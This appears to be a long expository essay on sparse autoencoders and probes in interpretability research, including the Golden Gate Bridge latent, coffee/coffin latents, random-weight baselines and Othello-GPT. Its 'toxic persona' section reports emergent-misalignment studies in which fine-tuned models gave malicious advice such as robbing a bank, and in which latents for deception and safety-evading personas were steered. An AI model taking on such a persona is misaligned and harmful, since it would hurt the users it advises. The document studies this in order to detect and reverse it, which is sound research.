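The invented layer with two neurons and three features can serve as an example. It stored cars, dogs and boats along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has learned three latents, A, B and C, with these same directions, that c is zero, and that λ is 0.2. A picture of a car produces the activations (1, 0). Here are four ways to rebuild them:

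| Values of A, B and C | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0, 0 | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The values 2, 1, 1 rebuild the activations perfectly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Without the penalty, this mixture would be as good as using A alone, and nobody could tell which latent represented the car. The penalty favours A alone, but it also makes A slightly too small, a known weakness called shrinkage. An encoder with the weights (1, 0) and the constant −0.1 for latent A would produce the 0.9 in the last row.

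This training doesn't use the words "car", "dog" or "boat", so someone has to look at the pictures that activate latent A to learn that it responds to cars. The training also doesn't use what the first network does with its activations, so researchers can name a latent from the inputs that activate it and then use the latent's effects on the output as a separate check.

### From 512 latents to 34 million

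Anthropic's researchers first tried the method on a very small language model, a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for this model and examined one with 4,096 most closely.

One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which a simple program can recognise, making the latent easy to test. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron behaved like this, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of other languages.

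A member of the team also scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 0 out of 14 for neurons and 12 for latents. A score of 12 meant that the rater had a confident and specific idea of what the latent responded to.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a model that people actually used. They applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. But in the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers still thought they had probably missed most of the model's features, and that the full set might be orders of magnitude larger.

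### The Golden Gate Bridge

The bridge latent is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. The texts that activate it most strongly nearly all mention the bridge. To check whether the latent was labelled correctly, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the latent. The label fitted the strong activations well. Weaker activations also occurred on text about other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks.

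The latent was also active for the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages such as Chinese, Russian and Greek. It responded to photographs of the bridge too, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. The researchers found it harder to test whether the latent responds every time the bridge comes up, because they had no unbiased way to collect suitable texts.

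The researchers then steered the model by holding the latent at ten times its highest recorded value, whatever the text was about. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence for the label, because they had chosen it from inputs alone, and a wrong label could easily have failed this test in conversations where the latent would normally be inactive.

However, no ordinary text activates the latent at ten times its maximum. Templeton and colleagues usually had to steer outside the normal range to get interesting results, and going much too far produced nonsense. Steering therefore shows what a direction can do to the model, but is weaker evidence of what that direction normally does.

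To find which latents contributed to an answer, the researchers switched latents off without changing the text. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer was Sacramento, and the five latents that contributed most to it responded to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Some were only weakly active. The California latent ranked 97th by strength of activation, so a researcher who looked only at the most active latents would have missed it.

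Schindler's standard also requires a label to distinguish a latent from its known rivals. The bridge latent has several rivals, which are the next most active latents on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". They respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. Because all of these latents are active on the same phrase, distinguishing them takes other text, such as Chinese text about the Golden Gate Bridge and English text about other bridges.

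### Latents that researchers went looking for

Researchers can find the bridge latent by starting with the concept, even though it seems a perfect example of finding something first and naming it later. Nobody could read all 34 million latents, so Templeton and colleagues mostly searched for concepts they had already chosen. They gave the model a phrase about the concept and looked at which latents were most active. Often they used several phrases, along with unrelated ones to rule out latents that responded to grammar or punctuation. Anyone who entered the bridge's name would find the bridge latent at the top of the list.

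This search resembles a what-that discovery, and it can fail. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

Other searches began with a vaguer idea. The researchers gave the model a short Python program with the variable "right" misspelt as "rihgt", and one latent was active almost continuously from the mistake onwards. It could have been responding to misspellings, or only to mistakes in Python. It also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence, and it responded to division by zero, where nothing is misspelt. The researchers concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code. When they raised the latent's activation, the model invented an error message for a program that worked. When they lowered it on a faulty program, the model gave the output that the program would have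 produced without the fault.

In one case, Templeton and colleagues began without a particular concept in mind. They asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, though it cannot do this. Among the latents active just before its answer, they found one that responded to people facing a dilemma. When they increased this latent's activation, the model replied that it still knew the word. They say they might not have predicted that this latent was involved, and they consider such finds an advantage of sparse autoencoders over probes, which require researchers to choose a concept first.

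In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) base their case for sparse autoencoders on this difference. They argue that the method has done badly at tasks that start from a known concept and well at tasks that look for an unknown one. In one evaluation they review, classifiers that used latents did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly across 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. In another, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a latent.

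They attribute the poor classification results to the autoencoder losing some of the information in the activations. This loss matters less to a researcher who doesn't know what to look for. In one study, researchers had a set of headlines and data on how much attention each received. They picked out the latents that best predicted attention, and only then found out what those latents responded to. They could then check the result without the latents by marking which headlines contained the concept and measuring its effect again.

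The paper uses "unknown" in a limited sense. A researcher may understand the concept of surprise but not know that surprise makes people click on a headline. Finding which familiar concept answers a question can be useful and unexpected, but unlike the discovery of oxygen, it does not require a new concept.

### The toxic persona

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI identified a latent by its effects before they named it. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it malicious in general. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The change was puzzling because the obvious description of the training, "bad advice about cars", has little to do with the behaviour.

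Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations. They then narrowed these down:

1. They measured each latent's average activation on 44 test questions, before and after the harmful training, and ranked the latents by how much they had risen. They kept 1,000.
2. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 and kept the 10 that produced the most malicious answers while the model remained coherent. Lowering these latents in the harmfully trained models made them behave better.
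3. They looked at the texts that activated each of the 10 most strongly and tried to say what it represented.

Until the last step, the researchers knew each latent only by its rank. Number 10 had the most control over the malicious behaviour, and they named it "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined. They had therefore shown that this latent mattered, and roughly what it did, without needing to know what it represented.

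This is closer to a that-what discovery than the bridge latent was, though the researchers had some expectations. They chose latents that produced malicious answers, so they could expect the texts to contain something unpleasant. They also had the idea of a persona available. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and some that the researchers trained to give bad answers wrote about adopting a "bad boy" persona. This is a different kind of evidence that supports the name, but it may also have made the name easier to think of.

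A year later, other researchers could look for personas from the start. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public weights. Harmful training strengthened latents related to sarcasm, deception and the personas people use to get around a model's safety training. Steering a single latent could make as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers malicious, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these latents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

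The agreement across models makes the persona latents less likely to be peculiar to GPT-4o, although both groups used sparse autoencoders. The two studies also approached the subject in different orders, as the discoverers of the positron had.

### How language models write and score labels

Researchers can study ten latents by hand, but not millions. To label a latent, they usually give a language model some texts that strongly activate it, often with others that don't, and ask what the first group has in common.

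One way to score the label is simulation. A model is given only the label and predicts how active the latent will be on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. Suppose the label is "references to coffee", the text is "a cup of coffee", and the real activations are 0, 2, 0 and 9. A prediction of 0, 1, 0 and 10 would score well. Bricken and colleagues tested each label this way on 540 tokens and found that labels for latents predicted activations much better than labels for neurons did.

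Another way to test a label is detection, in which a model reads whole texts and marks the ones that contain the concept in the label. Researchers then compare the model's marks with the texts that activate the latent. This is a simpler task, but it doesn't measure how strongly the latent activates or which word caused the activation.

Both scores depend on the choice of texts. Suppose a latent responds to any word beginning with "coff", and its label is "references to coffee". On five texts about coffee and five about the weather, the label gets a perfect detection score. If texts about coffins replace the ones about the weather, the score drops to 50%. Similarly, many neurons seem to have a single meaning to someone who looks only at their strongest activations, so Bricken and colleagues also tested weak and moderate ones.

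They also tested whether labels based only on inputs predicted effects, by having a model use each label to predict which tokens the latent would make more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels contained some information about what the latents did, but left out a good deal.

The texts used to write a label can also mislead researchers. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a neuron in BERT could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different one in another. Each description was reasonable given the texts it was based on, so a researcher with only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the description.

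Some methods choose names from a fixed list. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a model that represents pictures and words in the same space. They named each latent after the closest of the 20,000 most common English words. The latent named "asleep" responded to pictures of sleeping animals of several species.

This procedure names every latent, even when no word on the list fits. A large distance between a latent and its word gives some warning of a poor fit. Rao and colleagues asked people to judge the results and found that latents further from their words tended to respond to less coherent sets of pictures. A longer list might help with some of these latents, but no word will fit a latent whose pictures have nothing recognisable in common.

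### Coffee and coffins

The example about coffins comes from a real latent. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to repeat Anthropic's results on Meta's public model Llama 3.1, using existing dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for each of its 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers raised its activation, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita.

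Another latent, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff", and so also to "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, which it had previously continued with "coffin". When they reduced the latent's activation, the model used words such as "casket" instead.

Ronge and colleagues argue that this undermines the claim that sparse autoencoders extract human concepts, since the latent seems to represent a string of letters. But its behaviour is consistent, since it responds to "coff" and lowering it removes "coff" from the output. Layer 29 is also near the end of the network, just before the model selects its next token, so a latent for part of a word is not surprising there. The method found something real, but the automatic label misidentified it. A label based on inputs also failed to describe what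 the "John" neuron did.

Other labels were too vague to tell latents apart. Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and had different effects. Layer 18 alone contained five latents with labels about coffee. The researchers wrote a list of ten suitable terms for each, such as "WiFi" for the latent about café culture. The matching latent responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. One latent, labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own but did respond after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

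These labels do not complete a discovery by Schindler's standard, because they do not distinguish the latents from their rivals. Some of them might meet Hudson's standard, since "references to coffee" is usually enough to pick out the layer 29 latent from others in its layer when the text is not about funerals.

Steering was unreliable too. The researchers increased the activation of a latent for tennis and asked the model about its favourite sport. At a low setting, the answer changed from baseball to soccer. The model discussed tennis only at a higher setting.

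Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to look for problems, so the examples don't show how common such failures are. Their dictionaries were much smaller than Anthropic's largest, and a larger dictionary might separate some of the meanings these latents combine. But a label can be wrong even when its latent is consistent, and a larger dictionary would not necessarily fix that.

### Whether a latent is like a missing element

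Describing latents as discoveries that people make first and understand later faces a more basic objection. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, so before they look at a new latent, they expect it to have a meaning. A new latent may therefore be like an element that filled a gap in Mendeleev's periodic table. If so, it would not be a new sort of phenomenon on Kuhn's account, because the categories were ready in advance.

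The comparison works well for latents that researchers search for. Templeton and colleagues searched for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often its name appeared in the training text. The largest dictionary had about 12 million latents that were ever active, and a concept had an even chance of having one if its name appeared slightly less than once in every 12 million tokens. From this pattern, the researchers could estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion active latents to include a concept that appeared once in a billion tokens. They could also predict which missing elements would gain latents in a larger dictionary, much as Mendeleev predicted undiscovered elements.

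Mendeleev used his table to predict the properties of missing elements, so chemists knew what to look for. The assumption behind sparse autoencoders implies only that a latent will mean something. The table also had a definite set of gaps, whereas researchers choose the number of latents. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, and the largest had eleven more specific ones.

The meaning of a latent can also come as a surprise. The smallest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the next larger dictionary had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits, and Bricken and colleagues could explain the difference. Two neighbouring digits form a single token, so the model should not predict another digit after a single-digit token.

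The third latent seemed to follow no rule. Then the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. They decoded its other examples and found ordinary text, which the examples for the other two latents did not contain. Nobody had asked whether such a small model could distinguish encoded text from other encoded data.

This discovery followed the that-what order, since the researchers knew that a latent had a stable pattern of activity before they knew what the pattern was. If the objection is that researchers always know in advance what they will find, it fails. It still has some force, because base64 and ordinary text were both familiar, and the researchers did not have to change their idea of what a latent could be. They learned something new about the model by combining categories they already had.

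A latent that behaves contrary to the method's design is a more promising candidate for a new sort of phenomenon. Sparse autoencoders should produce latents that are usually inactive, but Ronge and colleagues found some active on more than 90% of tokens. One had a label about climate change and was active on nearly 97%. Other latents, including one labeled "monetary values and financial information", were far more active on the marker that opens every text than on any word. These may be related to the massive activations that other researchers had found at the first token, although Ronge and colleagues did not test this.

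The labels didn't show that anything was wrong. A language model that must say what a set of texts has in common will usually name a familiar concept. Most of the students in Bruner and Postman's experiment similarly called a trick card by the name of a normal one. Priestley, too, began by asking which known gas he had. Ronge and colleagues noticed the strange latents only because they compared the labels with how often the latents were active.

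## Whether extracted features belong to the network or to the method

The labels that language models write for latents often score well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how informative these scores are by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing.

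### Transformers with random weights

They used Pythia, a family of public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

1. The trained model.
2. The trained model with random numbers in place of nearly all its weights. The random numbers had the same average and spread as the originals. Only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token as it enters and leaves the model, kept their trained values.
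3. The same, but with random embeddings as well.
4. The model as it was before training began.
5. A control, in which the trained model received fresh noise in place of each token, so that "dog" became a different list of numbers every time it appeared.

They trained autoencoders on activations from several layers of each version and had a language model label 100 latents from each autoencoder. They scored the labels with fuzzing, in which a model sees texts with some tokens marked and uses the label to judge whether those tokens activate the latent. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect label gives 1.

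In the largest model, the trained and random versions scored about equally well, while the control scored close to 0.5. The paper lists two sample latents from each of eight layers. Averaging these 16 latents for four of the versions gives:

| Version of the largest model | Label score | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
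| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Trained, but given noise | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The sample is too small for the difference between 0.85 and 0.87 to matter. The last column measures how many different tokens a latent responds to, where 0 means a single token. It suggests why the random networks did so well. Some of their latents were easy to describe, such as one that responded only to the ampersand and scored a perfect 1, and another that responded only to "vegetables" and scored 0.96. In the trained network, a latent that was most active in passages about Procter & Gamble got a vague label about "fragments of words" and scored only 0.71.

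A label that looks wrong can still score well. One latent in a fully random network got the label "polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.95, but its listed examples are words containing "cou", such as "couple" and the French "parcourez". The label may have come from *merci beaucoup*, which also contains "cou".

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for such tidy latents in a network that has learned nothing. One is that the text already has a sparse structure, since any passage mentions only a few of the things it could mention, and that random weights preserve this structure. The invented layer, for example, stored cars, dogs and boats along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an untrained layer doubles the first number of each, adds the second to it, and leaves the second unchanged. The directions become (2, 0), (−0.13, 0.87) and (−1.87, −0.87), which are still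 separate directions that an autoencoder can find.

The other explanation is that random networks create some sparse structure of their own. The researchers passed sparse data and structureless noise through a small random network. Before this step, an autoencoder needed far fewer latents to describe the sparse data than the noise, but afterwards the difference was much smaller. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more for language models.

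The experiment shows only that a readable label and a good average score are not enough to establish that a network has learned something, because networks that have learned nothing can produce both. Heap and colleagues still say that some latents from trained models clearly come from learned computation, and they found latents in the trained model that responded to many different tokens and had accurate labels. Latents also depended less on single tokens in the deeper layers of trained models, but not in those of the random ones. The random versions of the smallest models scored fairly low, much as Bricken and colleagues had found with their one-layer model.

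The ampersand latent is not an artefact of the autoencoder either. The control used the same kind of autoencoder and the same text, but its latents made no sense because no token had a consistent list of numbers. So a latent has a third possible source besides the network's training and the method, which is the text itself, passed through a network that merely keeps one token distinct from another.

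Priestley's test for the goodness of air failed in a similar way, because it could not tell oxygen from common air.

### Random directions in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine what activates each latent. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

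On activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, these partly random autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones. The partly random ones scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of whether editing latents changes the model's answers precisely. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests does not show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

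That conclusion seems right, but the baselines are less random than they sound, because each could still learn a good deal. In the third version, a direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where it started. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting direction, and the encoder could learn exactly when that feature was present.

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so that they could check which features the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for about 71% of the variance. But three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input and sets the rest to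 zero, recovered 43%.

### Changing the seed

An autoencoder's training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learned different latents. They took this to mean that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a network has. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that the overlap between latents learned from different seeds can be as low as 30% for standard autoencoders.

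Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible, and averaged the cosine similarities of their directions. For TopK autoencoders on a language model, the average was 0.80. Every latent might have had a fairly similar partner, or most might have had a nearly identical partner and the rest poor matches, so the average doesn't show that 80% of the latents recurred. Still, the result suggests that some of the disagreement between runs comes from the type of autoencoder rather than the network.

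### Words that begin with "a"

The features extracted also depend on the size of the dictionary. One latent can become several in a larger dictionary, as Anthropic's San Francisco latent did. Researchers call this feature splitting. David Chanin and colleagues described a related problem, absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some of its instances and a more specific latent activates instead. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is complete, unique and made of units that cannot be divided further.

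Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, followed one feature through dictionaries of different sizes. They worked with Google's gemini-embedding-2, an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single list of numbers. The feature was "begins with *a*". The table shows the share of inputs with each beginning that a latent picked out:

| Size of dictionary | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
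|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | General "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | General "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 131,072 | General "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

In the dictionary of 2,048, the general latent fails to activate on about three-quarters of the inputs that begin with "ab". The "ab" latent activates on most of them instead. Its direction combines roughly 0.85 parts "ab" with 0.36 parts general "a", so the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations for such an input with one latent instead of two. It learns to use fewer latents because it is limited to 32 per input during training.

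A researcher who labelled the general latent "begins with *a*" would find that every strong example fitted. The latent's only errors are failures to activate on some inputs that begin with *a*, so the researcher would not find them by checking only examples that activate it. These failures are not evidence about the embedding model, which was the same throughout.

In the largest dictionary, the general latent is nearly complete again, and "ab" has a separate latent. Peng and colleagues had predicted this return. But the largest dictionary could also use 128 latents for each input. When they allowed the smaller dictionaries the same number, the general latent no longer lost its instances at intermediate dictionary sizes. The limit on active latents therefore seems to have caused more of the splitting than dictionary size did.

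### Tests that need no label

Researchers can check whether a latent recurs in another dictionary without naming it. Peng and colleagues made such checks part of a theory that assumes each activation is the sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list. They proved that if these features occur in enough different combinations, no other list can describe the activations exactly while using fewer features at a time. Any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many at a time.

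They also proved that larger dictionaries should recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. Many latents in a small dictionary should therefore reappear in every larger one. Earlier reports of splitting had led people to expect otherwise. In their tests on two embedding models, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the share was never more than 15%.

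This is good evidence that latents are not accidents of one run, but weaker evidence that the model learned them. The ampersand latent would probably recur too, because ampersands are common and a random network represents them consistently. Peng and colleagues did not run their tests on a model with random weights, and doing so would be a natural next step.

Switching latents off can rule out this possibility, because an untrained network already predicts so poorly that switching them off would not make its predictions worse. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent passed this test, so the model had been using something along that direction. But the test does not show that the latent is the right unit. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did as well as trained ones at editing a model's answers. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), *Functional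 Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*, applies here too.

 Two autoencoders can perform equally well without containing the same latents.

The benchmarks are another difficulty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the most widely used set and concluded that two of its measures should not be used to evaluate autoencoders. Both work by removing chosen latents and looking for a specific effect.

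Chance also produces false discoveries, since anyone who compares thousands of latents with some property of a text will find a few that match it by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled for this with a statistical method. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each marked as positive or negative, and the activations of 512 latents from the smallest Pythia model. For each latent, Enkhbayar generated a "knockoff", a set of random numbers related to the other latents much as the real one is but with no connection of its own to the reviews.

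A classifier then used the latents and the knockoffs together to predict whether each review was positive. Each latent's score was the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. An irrelevant latent is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive scores are due to chance. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the procedure selected 129 latents.

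Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. A latent for recipes or for French could be real but unrelated to whether a film review is positive. A latent for the word "terrible" might well pass the test even if it came from a random network. The test can be run without naming any latent, but someone has to choose a property of the text first, and "real" then means relevant to that property.

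Researchers can also test whether a latent is interpretable without describing it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* proposes that a latent is interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that do not. This test distinguishes a bad latent from a bad label, which would help with the Procter & Gamble latent, but the ampersand latent would pass it easily.

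### What the tests take for granted

These tests could support the view that discovery-that needs no name. Researchers could show that a latent recurs across seeds and dictionary sizes, that it has no counterpart when the network's weights are random, and that switching it off worsens the network's predictions, all while knowing the latent only by its number. Bogen and Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena fits this case well, since the researchers would have shown that something stable lies behind the readings without being able to say what it was. None of these studies put a single latent through all three tests, although a study could do so.

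The objection is that each test assumes a view of what a feature is. A network with random weights is a suitable control if a feature has to be something the network learned. If a feature is any property of the input that the network represents, the ampersand latent is a feature too, and the random network also has features. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders might be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs.

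Recurrence raises the same problem, because someone has to decide when two latents are the same. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the earlier invented table, the direction (0.8, −0.6) separated polite requests from blunt ones and neuron 1 alone did not, yet the two would count as a match because their similarity is 0.8. A match this close is much less likely to arise by chance in thousands of dimensions than in two, but a researcher still has to decide how much difference to allow. When Peng and colleagues compared latents from two different embedding models by their activations, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 raised the number of matches from about 11,000 to 27,000.

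The general "a" latent is a harder case, because no threshold resolves it. Its direction in the dictionary of 2,048 is almost the same as in the largest dictionary, so it is the same feature if we compare directions, but not if we compare activations, because it misses most inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Which comparison is right depends on whether a feature is a direction in the network (the vehicle) or a property of the inputs (the content).

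Two proposals from October 2026 define an atomic feature in these different ways. For Peng and colleagues, the atoms are whatever list describes the activations most compactly, whether or not people have words for them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from the concepts that people want to explain. Ideally, each latent should match one concept and each concept one latent, with no unused latents and only a few active at a time. They found that the latents with the largest share of the total activation were harder to interpret and more often duplicated one another, which they consider a defect in the dictionary. Under Peng and colleagues' definition, a latent that is merely hard to interpret need not be a defect, because an atom does not have to match any human concept.

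The objection is sound but more limited than it may seem. The tests require a general idea of what features are, not an account of the particular feature under test. Once researchers have agreed that a feature must recur, be learned and affect the output, they can establish that latent 38,618 in the largest dictionary is a feature before anyone notices that it responds to the letter "a". The two stages can therefore happen separately for individual latents, but on Kuhn's account such a latent is still not a new sort of thing.

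Whether atomic features exist at all is a question about the sort itself, and here the stages of discovery are harder to separate. Peng and colleagues had to say what an atom would be before they could predict that latents would persist and look for them. If the theory holds up, this will be a what-that discovery, closer to that of the Higgs boson than to that of oxygen. The situation now resembles the one at CERN in July 2012, when some rivals to the standard theory had not yet been ruled out.

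## The board position inside a game-playing network

Unlike sparse autoencoders, probes require researchers to choose a concept in advance. The best-known use of probes is on Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its creators looked for the board position inside the network and found it, but the way they described the squares hid how simply the network represents them.

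### A network trained on lists of moves

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

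Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a single token for the square where the player put a disc, and the training data contained no board, colours or rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings.

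To choose a legal move, a person has to know which squares are empty and which player owns each disc. The researchers therefore asked whether the network's activations contained this information.

### Reading the board with probes

A simple program can work out the true position from the moves. At many points in many games, Li and colleagues paired the state of each square (black, white or empty) with the network's activations, a list of 512 numbers at each layer. They trained a probe for each square on 80% of these pairs and tested it on the rest.

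A linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for each answer, then picks the highest. A nonlinear probe has a layer of neurons of its own, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways. These are the error rates at the best layer for each:

| Network | Linear probes | Nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
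| Trained on about 140,000 championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did far better, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

The standard objection to probes is that the probe itself may learn to compute the concept. Nanda gives an extreme example in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the board from the moves. It would get every square right even if the network had never computed the position.

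One reply is to measure how much a probe can learn on its own, and in 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for doing this. To check a probe for parts of speech, they gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can only predict them by memorising them. If it does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is not good evidence about the network.

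In a related check, Li and colleagues applied nonlinear probes to an untrained network. Its activations also depend on the moves, but the probes could not recover the board position from them.

The other reply is to intervene on the network's activations. Li and colleagues changed them in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state, and repeated this in each of the later layers. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well on positions that no legal game could reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses whatever the probe detected.

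### Mine and yours

Nanda found the result odd because he expected networks to represent concepts as directions, which a linear probe can read. He began by changing the last move of one arbitrarily chosen game and tracing the effects through the network. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 stood out. It responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was about to move, and to the opposite colours when White was about to move.

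This neuron responds to two patterns with opposite colours. In both, D1 belongs to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move, so the next square past D1 on the diagonal is a legal move if it is empty. Nanda guessed that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of whoever moves next.

A made-up example shows why this matters for a linear probe. Suppose the strength of one direction is 1 when the player about to move owns the disc on F5 and −1 when the opponent does. The first two rows show a black disc that stays on F5 for two successive moves. The last two show the same moves with a white disc.

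| Player to move | Disc on F5 | Strength | Label by colour | Label by owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | Black | Mine |
| White | Black | −1 | Black | Yours |
| Black | White | −1 | White | Yours |
| White | White | 1 | White | Mine |

The disc is the same in the first two rows, but the strength changes from 1 to −1. A probe for "mine" only has to check whether the strength is positive. A linear probe for "black" can't succeed, because black and white discs each produce both values.

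Adding whose turn it is as a second input would not help the linear probe. Let *s* be the strength, and let *t* be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe computes a score *as* + *bt* + *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed numbers. The two black rows score *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, whose average is *c*. The two white rows also average *c*, so no choice of numbers can give both black rows higher scores than both white ones.

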